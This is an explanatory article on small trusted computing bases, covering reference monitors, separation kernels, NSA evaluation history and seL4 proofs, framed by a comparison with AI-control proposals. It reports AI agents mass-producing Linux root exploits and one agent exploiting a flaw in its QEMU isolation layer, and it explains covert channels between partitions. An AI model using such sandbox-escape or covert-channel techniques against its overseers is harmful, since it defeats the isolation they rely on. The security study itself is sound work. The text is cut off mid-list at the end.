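# Can a single trusted base be made safe? The evidence from verified microkernels and separation kernels

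## What is a trusted base, and why keep it small?

A trusted computing base, or trusted base for short, is everything in a computer system whose failure can break the system's security. Anything outside it can crash or be taken over by an attacker without breaking that security. On most computers the largest part of the trusted base is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which divides memory, processor time and devices among the other programs and keeps those programs isolated from one another. Since the 1970s researchers and government agencies have tried to make kernels small enough for people to examine completely, and they have mathematically proved a few kernels correct. Some proposals for controlling AI systems use the same strategy of making one layer trustworthy so that the layers above it don't have to be.

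In this context, a "trusted" component is one that users depend on, whether or not it is reliable. A kernel full of faults is still trusted, because everyone who uses the machine relies on it.

### Privilege and the reference monitor

A processor has at least two modes. In privileged mode, a program can execute every instruction, reach every memory address and command every device. In user mode, the hardware blocks dangerous operations. The kernel runs in privileged mode. A browser or word processor runs in user mode as a process, which is a running program with its own region of memory.

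The hardware and the kernel protect that memory together. The kernel fills in a page table for each process, which maps the addresses the process uses to physical memory, and the processor applies that table to every access. If a process tries to access an address its table does not permit, the processor stops the access and transfers control to the kernel. To read a file or send a network packet, the process makes a system call, an instruction that switches the processor into privileged mode at an entry point the kernel has set up.

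Page tables are data in memory, and privileged code can rewrite them. Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018) conclude in *The Jury Is In* that any code running in privileged mode can bypass security, so all of it, including the driver for a forgotten wireless device, belongs to the trusted base.

The standard account of what a trusted base must do comes from a panel advising the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the panel's work. Fences and background checks deal with outsiders, but the panel worried about a malicious user who has a legitimate account and can write programs. Its answer was the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use another program, a piece of data or a device against a list of what that program may do. The list amounts to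 a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and entries such as "read" or "write".

The panel set three conditions for the monitor. It must be tamperproof, since an attacker who can alter the checks doesn't need to get past them. It must always be invoked, because any program that runs with the checks suspended becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same standard. And it must be small enough to analyze and test completely, because otherwise nobody can justifiably certify that it works in every case.

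Anderson applied the conditions to GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell mainframe, and it failed all of them. The hardware had a bounds register that kept each user's program inside its own memory. But programs had to call the GCOS supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with the bounds check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. If the supervisor itself is counted as the monitor, the monitor had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. Several penetration exercises had already succeeded against it, so it was not tamperproof either.

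Those attack exercises also explain why the panel cared so much about size. Hired attackers can reveal a flaw by breaking in, as every team the panel knew of had done, but a failed attack would not show that the system is secure. Certification therefore requires complete analysis, which is feasible only for something small.

The panel listed the assumptions behind the concept: that the system identifies its users correctly, that guards and locks protect the equipment, and that the hardware works. Kernel proofs still make the last assumption.

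### Monolithic kernels, microkernels, separation kernels and hypervisors

Linux, Windows and macOS have monolithic kernels, which run file systems, network protocols and device drivers in privileged mode. This design is fast and convenient for developers, but it makes the trusted base enormous. In 2018, Biggs and colleagues put Linux at 26 million lines of source code and a recent version of Windows at 60 to 65 million.

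A microkernel keeps in privileged mode only what cannot work anywhere else: switching between processes, controlling memory and passing messages. The file system and each driver run as ordinary processes, called servers. To get a file, an application sends the file server a message and waits for the answer. An attacker who takes over the network server gains only that server's powers. This design requires more switching, because a service request that takes two changes of processor mode in a monolithic system takes four through a microkernel, plus two changes of process. The extra switching badly slowed several microkernels of the 1980s. The L4 family, which began in the 1990s, cut the round trip to roughly 500 to 800 processor cycles, a fraction of a microsecond. Its best-known member, seL4, has 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code and was the first kernel whose code was proved correct.

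A separation kernel divides one machine into partitions that interact only through permitted channels, as though each partition were a separate computer and the channels were the only cables. John Rushby proposed the design in 1981 for systems whose main purpose is security. A microkernel can also be a separation kernel, since "microkernel" refers to what a kernel leaves out and "separation kernel" to what it enforces.

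A hypervisor runs whole operating systems, each in an isolated virtual machine that looks like real hardware to the operating system inside it. Anderson listed this as one of two routes to a secure system, citing IBM's CP-67 and VM/370. The approach is attractive because old software runs unchanged. Linux in a virtual machine has all its usual faults, but an attacker who takes it over must still get through the hypervisor. Hypervisors vary greatly in size, so knowing that a system uses one gives little idea of how much code its owner is trusting.

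### Faults per thousand lines

How much does size matter? Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, uses a rule of thumb from software engineering: 1 to 3 faults per 1,000 lines of code. Linux now has about 40 million lines, going by figures in OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026), an article on a Russian open-source news site. The sums are short:

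- 40,000,000 lines ÷ 1,000 × (1 to 3) = 40,000 to 120,000 faults
- 10,000 lines ÷ 1,000 × (1 to 3) = 10 to 30 faults

The absolute numbers are unreliable. The published fault densities that Biggs and colleagues cite date from 1997 and 2004 and range from 0.5 to an average of 6 per 1,000 lines. Even at the lowest density, they expected about 13,000 faults in the 2018 Linux kernel. The ratio between the two kernels is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the exact density. If both have the same density, the larger kernel has 4,000 times as many faults.

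However, attackers can't exploit every fault. Many faults only produce a wrong message or a slow response, and others are in drivers for hardware that a given machine lacks. To exploit the rest, an attacker has to reach the faulty code, control what goes wrong there, and then defeat the defences around it.

A recent experiment gives some idea of how many faults survive that filter. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November 2026, describes an automated search of the Linux kernel that confirmed 948 privilege-escalation flaws, each of which lets an ordinary user take full control of the machine ("root"). Leong (2026), in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*, describes the stages. Scout agents picked promising areas of code, analyst agents looked for suspicious logic, and triage agents tried to reproduce each suspected flaw in a virtual machine,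 succeeding with 1,724. Exploit agents then turned 948 of those into working attacks against standard defences, such as placing the kernel at a random position in memory.

OpenNET reports that the scouts had narrowed the search to 2.8 million lines, 7% of the code. The search therefore found about 0.6 reproducible security flaws per 1,000 lines, which is already above the most optimistic estimate for faults of every kind, but the scouts chose this code because it looked fragile. OpenNET also reports that only 21 of the root exploits worked in the hardened setting of Google's kernelCTF contest, which exposes much less of the kernel to the attacker. Some of that drop must come from the extra defences, but it fits the general argument that privileged code does less harm when an attacker can't reach it.

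The count of 948 depends on the model doing the searching as well as on the kernel. In June, The Hacker News (2026) reported 24 such exploits from an earlier OpenAI effort. Fikar, in *OpenAI našlo 948 lokálních eskalací práv v linuxovém jádře*, reports that the new model found about five times as many root flaws as the company's July model, even though developers had been patching the kernel in the meantime, so 948 is a lower bound. An attacker needs only one of these exploits. The run cost $1.2 million, or roughly $1,300 per exploit, whereas hacking contests pay $20,000 to $70,000 for a comparable one.

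While an agent was attacking a piece of kernel code, its attempts kept crashing, and it traced the crashes to a fault in QEMU. The experiment relied on this emulator for isolation, so QEMU was part of its trusted base. Another agent later wrote a working exploit for that fault as well, according to OpenNET.

### Specifications, proofs and channels

By the same arithmetic, a kernel of 10,000 lines still has 10 to 30 faults, all in privileged code. Microkernels do get broken, and Heiser points to critical vulnerabilities in three commercial systems built on them, QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx. But a kernel this small gives developers a chance to eliminate the remaining faults by proof.

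A proof needs a specification, a precise statement of what the program is supposed to do. For the system call that adds a page of memory to a process, the specification might require that if the caller holds the right to the page, the page table gains one entry for it and nothing else changes, and that otherwise nothing changes and the caller receives an error. Testers run the code on the inputs they think of, whereas a proof of functional correctness shows that the code does only what the specification allows, for every input and from every state the kernel can be in. The usual method, refinement, is to show that each behaviour of the code is also a behaviour of the specification.

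Such proofs are far too long for a human referee to check. People, and lately AI systems, write them in a proof assistant, and a small program verifies each step. A proof verified this way is called "machine-checked". The reader doesn't have to trust that it was written carefully, but still has to believe that the checker works, that the assumptions about hardware and unproved code are true, and that the specification describes something worth having.

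Keeping secrets is harder to specify than keeping data intact, because information can leak without any forbidden access to memory. Suppose two partitions draw on one pool of free memory, and each can see how much is left. A program in one partition can use up the pool to signal a 1 or leave it alone to signal a 0, while a cooperating program in the other partition checks how much remains. This is a storage channel, a leak through a stored value that one program can change and another can read. A timing channel leaks information through how long events take. For example, the first program can fill the processor's cache, a small fast memory that both partitions share, and the second can measure that its own reads have slowed down.

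Proofs can deal with storage channels if the specification includes the stored value. However, Heiser notes that the seL4 proofs cannot exclude timing leaks, because the formal processor models they rely on deliberately leave out how long instructions take.

### What a microkernel would have done to Linux's worst flaws

For decades, the case for small trusted bases rested on argument and anecdote. Biggs and colleagues tried to quantify it. They took all 115 Linux vulnerabilities listed as critical in the public catalogue as of late 2017, meaning those with a severity score of at least 9 out of 10. They then imagined an operating system with everything Linux offers, built from separate servers on top of seL4 and running a flawless application that needs the network, stored files and the display. For each vulnerability, they asked what an attacker could still do to that application, assuming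 the worst effect consistent with the catalogue entry. Two authors judged every vulnerability independently, and the third settled disagreements. Three entries were too vague to classify, which left 112.

| Effect of the microkernel design | Flaws | Share | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed by the design alone | 33 | 29% | 29% |
| Removed only if the microkernel is verified | 12 | 11% | 40% |
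| Reduced to the loss of one service | 19 | 17% | 57% |
| Reduced, but attacker can still read or alter some data | 43 | 38% | 96% |
| Unchanged | 5 | 4% | 100% |

For example, a driver for wireless peripherals mishandled a negative number and let an attacker write into kernel memory. If the driver had run as a server outside the kernel, it would have had no access to that memory. On some Nexus devices, Linux mishandled a type of memory page. Any kernel must handle such pages itself, so only a correct kernel avoids this kind of flaw. A touchscreen driver on a phone had legitimate access to a bus through which an attacker could rewrite the startup software. No kernel design can prevent this, because the startup software runs before the kernel does.

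The paper's headline figure, that 96% of the flaws would no longer be critical, is the weakest one to quote because it includes 43 flaws that would still expose some of the application's data. The 40% figure is more solid, with a stated margin of error of nine percentage points.

All of these results call for caution because Heiser is one of the creators of seL4, and the three people who made every judgement also argue for microkernels. The paper does not report how often the two assessors disagreed. The judgements can also depend on delicate assumptions. The text scores one file-system flaw as only a loss of service, assuming that the application encrypts its files, while the full table of results lists the same flaw as a loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The authors concede that applications which distrust their own file system are a best case, and that most existing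 ones are not built that way. The paper also counts the flaws that a redesign would remove from Linux, but not those that programmers would introduce while writing dozens of new servers and the message formats between them.

The percentages also don't apply to OpenAI's 948. The severity score is higher for flaws that an attacker can exploit remotely, whereas privilege escalation starts from an account on the machine.

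Still, the direction of the result is hard to dispute, since it follows from where the code runs. It is more surprising that so little of the gain depends on proof. The structure alone removes 33 of the 112 flaws, and only 12 more require proof. That split probably understates what verification contributes, because the study considers each flaw separately. An attacker who has captured a driver can then attack the microkernel underneath, which may still have its 10 to 30 faults if it is unverified.

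## What did government evaluation of separation kernels establish?

Until researchers proved seL4 correct, a government that needed a trustworthy kernel had to rely on evaluation. In an evaluation, a laboratory or agency checks a product against published requirements. Its staff read the design, repeat the tests, try to break in and, at the highest levels, examine mathematical arguments about the design. The US government wrote a set of these requirements for separation kernels, based on ideas that go back to John Rushby's work in England around 1980.

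### Rushby's separate machines

By 1981 several US projects had built kernels that enforced one rule across the whole machine: information could move from a lower classification to a higher one, but not the reverse. Rushby (1981) argued in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* that ordinary work often conflicted with this rule. A print spooler, the program that queues documents for the printer, has to read files of every classification, so it runs at the highest one. It should delete each file after printing it, but deleting an unclassified file changes something at a lower level, which the kernel forbids. Designers therefore declared the spooler a "trusted process" and exempted it from the rule. The trusted base then consisted of the kernel plus every exempt program, and nobody had formally specified the requirements an exempt program must meet.

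The ACCAT Guard, a military message filter, was an even worse fit. It passed messages between a highly classified system and a less classified one, and a human officer had to approve every message sent to the less classified system. Its designers built it on a kernel that forbade sending information in that direction, so the Guard relied on programs exempt from the rule to do its main job.

Rushby proposed to start from separate boxes instead. In a device that encrypts a computer's network traffic, for example, a "red" box receives plain text from the computer and sends it through an encryption unit to a "black" box, which is connected to the network. The two boxes also have to exchange packet headers unencrypted, so they are joined by a second cable with a small program on it, the censor, which checks that the traffic looks like headers. If there are no other cables, the censor is the only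 security-critical software. The large, messy program in the red box could still hide data in the headers, but the censor limits that leak to a tolerable rate.

A separation kernel puts all the boxes on one processor and must ensure that the programs inside run as if the boxes were still separate. It doesn't use classifications, which the censor handles, and it grants no exemptions.

Rushby's working example, the Secure User Environment, ran on a PDP-11/34 minicomputer and took up about 5,000 words of memory, including data. The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment had kept it that small by leaving out features. Each partition had a fixed region of memory. There was no scheduler, so a partition ran until it gave up the processor and could hang the whole machine. Rushby treated this as a reliability problem because the machine had only one job. The designers also banned direct memory access,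 which lets a device write to memory without going through the processor's protection hardware.

### Proof of separability

To verify such a kernel, Rushby compares the real machine with an imaginary private machine for each partition. Let red(s) be the state of the red partition's private machine when the real machine is in state s. The kernel isolates red if six conditions hold:

1. When an operation for red takes the real machine from s to s′, red(s′) is what red's private machine would have reached from red(s) by its own version of that operation.
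2. When an operation for any other partition takes s to s′, red(s′) = red(s).
3. When one of red's devices acts, the effect on red depends only on that action and on red(s).
4. When anyone else's device acts, red(s) stays the same.
5. If red(s) = red(t), red's devices produce the same outputs in s and t.
6. If red(s) = red(t), the next operation for red is the same in both.

Information flow analysis, an older method, checks only the labels on variables, so it rejects the kernel's most basic operation, switching between partitions. Switching from red to black is secure, but the kernel must save red's registers and load black's, so the operation involves both partitions' data. The six conditions compare values instead, and they also cover interrupts, which the older method did not.

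These conditions describe total isolation, but useful systems need channels between partitions. Rushby's solution was to remove the channels for the analysis only. If the red and black partitions communicate through a shared object X, the analyst replaces X with X1 in red's code and X2 in black's. If the partitions are then completely isolated, X was the only channel between them.

In *Proof of Separability* (1982), Rushby worked out what the conditions guarantee and had to weaken the goal twice. The natural definition of isolation is that each user's outputs depend only on that user's inputs. But a busy user can delay another user's outputs, so Rushby collapsed repeated values, turning 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 into 1, 2, 3. The definition therefore ignores timing and doesn't rule out timing channels. He then allowed one of the two output sequences being compared to stop early, so a user who crashes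 the machine doesn't violate the definition. Rushby called timing channels and such crashes real security flaws, but thought a simple kernel could not exclude them.

The final conditions also rest partly on judgement. Rushby derived a version of them for a machine that receives all its input at the start. He then asserted the conditions for a realistic machine, which receives input throughout, based on that experience, so anyone who accepts a proof of separability is also trusting his choice of conditions.

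### Two kernels, two kinds of assurance

A1, the top class in the Defense Department's evaluation criteria of the 1980s, required a formal model of the security policy, a formal specification of the design and a proof that the two agreed. It required only an informal demonstration that the code matched the specification.

Digital Equipment Corporation aimed for A1 with its VAX security kernel, begun in 1981. Paul Karger and other members of the team described it in *A Retrospective on the VAX VMM Security Kernel* (1991). The kernel was a hypervisor that ran Digital's operating systems, VMS and ULTRIX-32, in virtual machines at different classifications on one computer. Unlike Rushby's kernel, it enforced the classifications itself. The team changed the processor's microcode to support virtual machines, wrote formal specifications, controlled every change to the code and searched for covert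 channels. To limit those channels, they also made the clocks that programs could read less precise. The kernel ran fast enough that the developers did much of their work in virtual machines on it.

Digital tried the kernel at customer sites but cancelled it in 1990, before selling any, because it expected too few buyers and export controls shrank the market further. The VAX kernel shows that a team could engineer a full hypervisor to this standard, but it never completed an A1 evaluation or faced years of attack in the field.

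At the Naval Research Laboratory, Constance Heitmeyer and colleagues (2006) got closer to the code, on a much smaller kernel. Theirs ran an embedded device and had about 3,000 lines of C and assembly, and they needed evidence for an official evaluation. They split data separation into five properties:

- activity in one partition doesn't change another partition's memory;
- activity in one partition doesn't depend on another's data;
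- the kernel clears a partition's memory between uses;
- only one partition processes data at a time;
- that processing leaves the kernel's shared memory alone.

The team wrote a compact specification of the kernel and used the proof assistant PVS to prove that the specification had all five properties. They then annotated the code with what must hold before and after each relevant piece, and identified which parts could access protected memory so that they could concentrate on those. However, people argued by hand that the C code matched the specification, so a mistake in that step could still have gone unnoticed.

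Rockwell Collins built its separation kernel into the microcode of its AAMP7G processor. The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, certified the chip partly because of a formal proof of the kernel. *Turnstile* (2007) describes a message guard based on the certified chip. The guard's designers put start-up, audit and health monitoring in separate partitions from the core guard function so that they could analyse that function independently. This is close to what Rushby had wanted for the ACCAT Guard.

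### The Separation Kernel Protection Profile

In 2003 the NSA decided to write a protection profile for separation kernels, a set of general requirements that any vendor's kernel could meet. Protection profiles are part of the Common Criteria, the international standard for security evaluation. *Separation Kernel Protection Profile Revisited* describes the work, which took four years. Levin, Nguyen and colleagues wrote both the paper and the profile. Three of them were from the Naval Postgraduate School and one was from MITRE, a non-profit research contractor. The finished profile, the Information Assurance Directorate's *U.S. Government Protection Profile for Separation Kernels in Environments Requiring High Robustness* (2007), was the first that the US government had sanctioned for a "high robustness" product.

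At start-up, a kernel that meets the profile reads a "configuration vector", a file that lists the partitions and the permitted flows between them. The profile has one set of rules for whole partitions and another for individual programs and resources. The two sets can conflict. For example, the partition rules may bar partition A from writing to partition B, while a finer rule lets one program in A write to one buffer in B. The way the two sets combine changed several times.

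| Version of the policy | Can the program write? |
|---|---|
| Original, 2004 | No: both levels must permit it |
| NSA's direction, September 2006 | Yes: the finer rule takes priority |
| Final | No if the partition policy is active; yes if only the finer policy is |

Levin and colleagues call the final policy more complicated and less restrictive than their original, and suggest that vendors use the original as the default. A kernel could therefore conform to the profile and still enforce a looser policy than the original.

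The profile covered much more than the kernel's code. The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), the US programme that runs these evaluations, described the requirements in its *Validation Report U.S. Government Protection Profile for Separation Kernels* (2007). The profile required cryptographic protection during delivery, so that nobody could swap the kernel on its way to the customer. It also covered the tools that translate the configuration, the loading and start-up of the system, recovery from failures, and the hardware. NSA staff had to attack each product and show that it resisted an attacker with "high attack potential".

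The profile listed exploitation of covert channels as a threat, but it also assumed that if a kernel has covert storage or timing channels, every program running on it is trustworthy enough, given the data it can access, not to use them. This is a reasonable requirement for someone designing a system from known components, but it excludes the threat from a partition whose code an attacker may have taken over.

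### INTEGRITY-178B

The only product family to pass was INTEGRITY-178B, Green Hills Software's operating system for aircraft and weapons. NIAP certified it in 2008, running on a single circuit board with a PowerPC processor. Green Hills Software (2011) announced a second certification in March 2011, for a version that supported more programming interfaces, a file system and basic networking. The company says the system runs in the F-22 and F-35 fighters, the B-2 bomber and the Boeing 787.

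Both certificates were at "EAL6+". Common Criteria assurance levels run from EAL1 to EAL7 and indicate how deeply the evaluators examined a product, whatever the product does. At EAL6 the developer must describe the design in a structured notation with fixed meanings and supply a formal model of the security policy, and the product must withstand analysis by skilled attackers. EAL7 adds formal proof about the design. The plus sign means the evaluation included requirements beyond the standard package.

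Control Global's *Green Hills Software's Integrity OS gets NIAP security certification*, a trade article that reads like vendor copy, contrasts this evaluation with EAL4+, the usual level for commercial operating systems. It describes this evaluation as including complete test coverage of the functional requirements, formal specifications, and NSA testers with full access to the source code. Its claim that EAL4+ requires no look at source code is exaggerated, since evaluators at that level inspect a sample, but this evaluation did go deeper.

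The evaluation also included a proof, in which Raymond Richards and colleagues at Rockwell Collins used the proof assistant ACL2 to show that a detailed model of the kernel kept its partitions separate. Reviewers then compared the model with the C code by reading them side by side, so the link between the proof and the code depended on human care, as it did for the Naval Research Laboratory's kernel.

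### Why the NSA withdrew the profile

In guidance summarised in January 2009, NSA staff considered four ways of using an evaluated separation kernel to handle data of several classifications on one processor. They gave detailed advice for three. For the fourth, they told designers to start again with another architecture, because no reasonable guidance would have countered the threat. Evidently, an evaluated kernel could not secure a system whose overall architecture was unsuitable.

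In 2011 the agency withdrew the profile. Its notice lists four difficulties in supporting evaluations: maintaining assurance, scalability, cost, and complexity, all "when applied to complex commodity platforms". One of the three documents it cites as reasons is *Separation Kernels on Commodity Workstations*. An evaluator of an ordinary PC would have to understand its firmware, graphics hardware and management processors as well as the kernel, whereas the first INTEGRITY-178B certificate covered one embedded board. The NSA also objected that conformance to the profile alone gave too little confidence that a larger system built on the product would protect national security information.

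A 2020 Aviation Today article reports that the NSA still considered separation kernels a sound choice for security-critical systems and told industry to keep consulting the profile. The agency would stop certifying operating systems on their own and instead look at the evidence for a whole system in its setting.

Two competing vendors disagreed in that article about whether the old certificates still mattered. Markus Jastroch of SYSGO, which sells the rival kernel PikeOS, said that to his company's knowledge nobody had maintained a certificate under the profile in nine years, so any flaws found since then remained unmitigated in the certified products. Richard Jaenicke, marketing director at Green Hills, conceded that this was technically correct for the certified version but called it irrelevant. He said his company updated the system for each customer and supplied new evidence to the same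 standard, and that the public vulnerability catalogue had no entries for INTEGRITY-178.

Neither Jastroch nor Jaenicke proved much. Jastroch named no flaw. Jaenicke's figure of zero is a good sign, but few independent researchers can get a closed-source system for fighter aircraft, and those who find a flaw may not be free to publish it. Jastroch was right that a certificate applies only to the version the evaluators examined, and that later versions need new work. The problem is not limited to one profile. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025), while auditing the Pentagon's response to flaws in Ivanti's network products, reported concerns about how NIAP evaluates and certifies commercial products for national security systems.

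Interest in a common standard continued after the withdrawal. *MILS Community Feedback on the Separation Kernel Protection Profile Draft* records responses to a newer draft with add-on modules and compares that draft with the kernels vendors sell.

### Flaws in commercial microkernel systems

Heiser cites an entire public catalogue for the critical vulnerabilities in QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, without identifying particular flaws or versions. Each of those names covers a family of products, and a flaw in one product may be unrelated to the one that evaluators certified.

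The best-known QNX case, from 2021, was a fault in the C library, outside the microkernel. A program can call the library function calloc to request memory for a number of items of a given size, and calloc multiplies the number by the size. In older versions of QNX the product could overflow, so the program received much less memory than it had requested and could write past the end. The affected products included a release with a safety certificate.

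The catalogue has a group of entries from 2019 for version 5.0.4 of INTEGRITY, the general-purpose product. They concern a remote command shell and a web server from another supplier, Interpeak, and do not name INTEGRITY-178B. Heiser gives no detail about Lynx, and according to Jaenicke, INTEGRITY-178 was the only operating system ever certified under the profile.

So none of these cases is a known break of a kernel that passed the US profile. They are better evidence that an attacker who controls the web server or memory library of a critical device may have all the access he needs. A kernel evaluation would have revealed little about either component.

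### What an evaluator checks and what a proof checks

Evaluators check practical matters that a kernel proof does not cover, such as whether the kernel on the board is the one the developer shipped, whether it starts in a secure state, whether the configuration tool is reliable, and whether skilled attackers can break in. Heiser lists correct start-up code and correct hardware among the assumptions of the seL4 proofs. The profile's evaluators had to examine start-up and include the hardware in the evaluation rather than assume both were correct, although they could still miss a fault.

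Evaluators could not cover every case. Testing every requirement means running at least one test for each, but a faulty line may do damage only after a rare sequence of calls that nobody tried. Penetration testing has the weakness that Anderson's panel pointed out. Within its assumptions, a machine-checked proof about the code covers every sequence of calls, and reviewers no longer have to judge by reading whether the C matches the model.

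When a developer changes an evaluated kernel, people must work out which of their earlier judgements still hold, and this upkeep was among the difficulties that led the NSA to give up. With a verified kernel, the developer can rerun the proof checker to find out whether the proof still holds after a change. The checker stops at the first step that no longer follows, and repairing the proof can then take a long time.

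## What has been proved about seL4?

On 29 July 2009, the developers of the seL4 microkernel finished a proof that about 8,500 lines of C do only what a specification allows. The proof assistant Isabelle checked the proof. That day the developers removed the last "sorry", Isabelle's marker for a theorem assumed but not yet proved.

Researchers have since extended the result to theorems about security and to the machine code that the processor runs. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes how these proofs fit together. The newest proofs come from Proofcraft, a company that leaders of the original project founded in 2021.

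### What the kernel provides

seL4 provides threads, address spaces, message passing, simple notifications, and controlled access to memory and interrupts. Everything else runs outside it, including all device drivers except the one for the timer. The version that Klein and colleagues describe has six system calls. One gives up the processor, and a program can use the other five only if it holds a capability for the object concerned.

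A capability is a token that names an object and the rights its holder has over it. Programs can't forge one because the kernel stores each program's capabilities in tables in kernel memory, and the program can refer to them only by position, as in "send this message using the capability in slot 5". If slot 5 is empty, or its capability only allows receiving, the call fails.

Heiser argues that capabilities also protect against "confused deputy" attacks, in which a program causes a more privileged one to misuse its powers. Suppose a print server may write to the system log but its client may not. If the client can choose any file name for the server's output, it can name the log, and the server will write there. In a capability system, the client must pass the server a capability for the output file. The client has no capability for the log, so it cannot direct the output there.

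Unlike most kernels, seL4 sets aside a fixed amount of memory for itself at start-up and gives the first user program capabilities for all the rest, which is called "untyped" memory. That program divides the memory among the others. To create a thread, a program must "retype" a piece of untyped memory into a thread control block, where the kernel stores the thread's state. Programs create page tables and capability tables in the same way. The kernel records which capabilities derive from which, so the owner of the original can later revoke all those derived from it and get the memory back.

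The kernel therefore has no memory pool of its own, so two partitions can't signal to each other by draining one. A system designer can still reintroduce the problem by giving both partitions the same memory server, but then the channel is in a program outside the kernel.

### A design shaped by the proof

Kernel programmers usually start from the hardware and work upwards for speed, whereas proof engineers prefer to start from a simple model. The seL4 team wrote a prototype that both groups could use in Haskell, a functional programming language. The programmers could connect it to a simulated processor and run real programs on it, and a tool could translate it into Isabelle for the proof engineers. Once the design had settled, the team rewrote the kernel by hand in C, because Haskell needs a runtime system much bigger than seL4.

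Concurrency would have made the proof much harder, because if an interrupt can arrive between any two lines of the kernel, the prover must consider every possible interleaving. seL4 therefore runs with interrupts mostly off. During a few long operations, such as destroying a large object, it checks at chosen points whether an interrupt is waiting. If one is, seL4 records its progress in the object, leaves the kernel, handles the interrupt and restarts the call.

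Most calls also have two phases. The kernel first checks the arguments and the caller's authority without changing anything, then carries out the operation, which can no longer fail. The proof therefore doesn't have to show that the kernel correctly undoes a half-finished operation.

The programmers also gave up taking the address of a local variable, calling a function through a pointer and using "goto" in their C code. They kept global state down to five arrays, two integers and four pointers, since any code in the kernel could damage it. Even so, the parts of a microkernel depend heavily on one another, so the prover can't treat them as separate modules.

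### Refinement, from the specification to C

The specification has two levels. The abstract specification describes what each system call does, down to the binary format of its arguments, but not how the kernel does it. The executable specification, which a tool generates from the Haskell prototype, also specifies the data structures and algorithms.

In the abstract specification of 2014, for example, the scheduler picks any thread that is ready to run, or the idle thread. In the executable specification, it searches a set of queues from the highest priority to the lowest, and the C code does the same with pointers and arrays. All three are consistent because the abstract specification allows any ready thread to be picked, including the one with the highest priority. But anyone who relies on priorities has to look at the executable specification, since the abstract one would also permit a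 kernel that ignored them.

The relation between the levels is refinement: every behaviour of the lower level must also be a behaviour of the one above. A behaviour here is a sequence of states with everything that user programs can see. Sequences can be endless, so the team proved refinement one step at a time, by a method called forward simulation. Let s be a state of the C program and σ a state of the specification. The prover chooses a relation R that links each s to the σ it represents, with the user-visible parts equal, and then proves this for every operation:

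*If R(s, σ) holds and the program can go from s to s′, then the specification can go from σ to some σ′ for which R(s′, σ′) holds.*

If the two also start in related states, the specification can match the program forever.

Take a simplified capability lookup, in a table with eight slots:

- In the specification, the table is a function T from the slot numbers 0 to 7 to capabilities. The operation lookup(n) returns T(n) if n is at most 7, and otherwise an error.
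- In the C code, the table is 64 bytes of memory starting at address b. The operation lookup(n) returns an error if n is greater than 7. Otherwise it reads the 8 bytes starting at b + 8n and decodes them.

R holds if, for every n from 0 to 7, decoding the 8 bytes at b + 8n gives T(n). The proof has two cases. If n is at most 7, the C code returns the decoded bytes, which equal T(n) because R holds. If n is greater than 7, both lookups return an error. Neither changes the state, so R still holds afterwards.

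If the programmer forgot the check on n, a request for slot 9 would read the bytes at b + 72, beyond the end of the table, and decode whatever was there. The specification allows only an error, so no step of the specification would match the code's behavior, and the proof would fail. In an unverified kernel, an attacker who controlled those bytes could forge a capability.

Operations that change memory are harder to verify. To delete the capability in slot 5, the C code writes zeros to the 8 bytes at b + 40. R still holds for this table, but if another program's table overlapped those bytes, the deletion would corrupt that table. The prover must therefore show that kernel objects never overlap in any state the kernel can reach. Such a property is called an invariant, and every kernel operation must preserve it.

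Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 invariants, which took far more work than the refinement steps. The hardest concern the reuse of memory. Before the kernel retypes a block, it must ensure that nothing still refers to an object inside it. It does this by checking one pointer to see whether any capability derives from the block's capability. This check is enough because of two invariants. Every object in use has a capability somewhere, and every capability for an object inside a block derives from the block's capability. So if no capability derives from the block's, no object inside the block is in use.

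The team proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one. Refinement is transitive, so the C code refines the abstract specification. The proof models user programs as making arbitrary changes to the memory they can access and arbitrary calls to the kernel, so it covers both buggy and malicious programs.

The team also used the method to verify a major optimisation. Microkernels depend on fast messages, so seL4 has a "fastpath", a hand-tuned routine for the most common kind of message. On the 532 MHz Arm processor the team measured, a call took 220 cycles on the fastpath and 1,522 on the ordinary route. The fastpath performs steps in a different order, but the team proved that the result is the same.

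### Taking the compiler out of the trusted base

A compiler translates seL4's C code into machine instructions, and a linker assembles the parts. The original proof assumed that both worked, but a fault in either could produce a faulty kernel from correct source. The team uses the GCC compiler, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code, many times more than the kernel.

One remedy would have been to use CompCert, a compiler with its own correctness proof. When the team first tried it, the verified kernel crashed because the instructions for the linker relied on GCC behavior that the C standard doesn't guarantee. More fundamentally, Klein and colleagues understood CompCert's theorem to apply only to programs that obey the C standard, which kernels break on purpose, for instance by treating a number as a memory address.

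They chose translation validation instead. This method makes no attempt to prove that a compiler is always right, and checks its output for one program. For seL4 it works as follows:

1. A tool reads the finished binary and, using a formal model of the Arm instruction set, turns the machine code of each function into a mathematical function. Researchers had tested that model extensively against real processors.
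2. Other tools translate this function, and the one that the C proof uses, into a common language of flow graphs.
3. Automatic solvers try to prove that the binary version refines the C version. For a loop, the tool looks for points where the two versions can be matched up and then argues by induction over the passes through them.

The compiler can be large and unreliable, because a wrong translation makes the check fail. Users must now trust the validation tool, the solvers and the instruction-set model, which together are still far less to trust than GCC. Unlike the chain from specification to C, the chain from specification to binary is not a single theorem in Isabelle, because the solvers work outside it.

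In 2014, when GCC optimised lightly, the method worked for every function in the original proof except the routines that control hardware directly, which the C proof had already assumed correct. At the stronger setting that developers normally used, it worked for 214 of 266 functions. Another 38 were hardware routines or included code from them, and the tool could not handle the remaining 14. Using the checked, lightly optimised binary typically made the kernel 15 to 25% slower.

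Binary verification for RISC-V, an open processor design, followed in May 2021. According to *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (Heiser, 2021), RISC-V was the first 64-bit architecture with a checked binary.

### What functional correctness excludes

Since the specification contains no crashes and no stray memory accesses, a kernel that refines it can't have them either. Within the proof's assumptions, the verified code has:

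- no buffer overflows, stack overflows or array accesses out of bounds;
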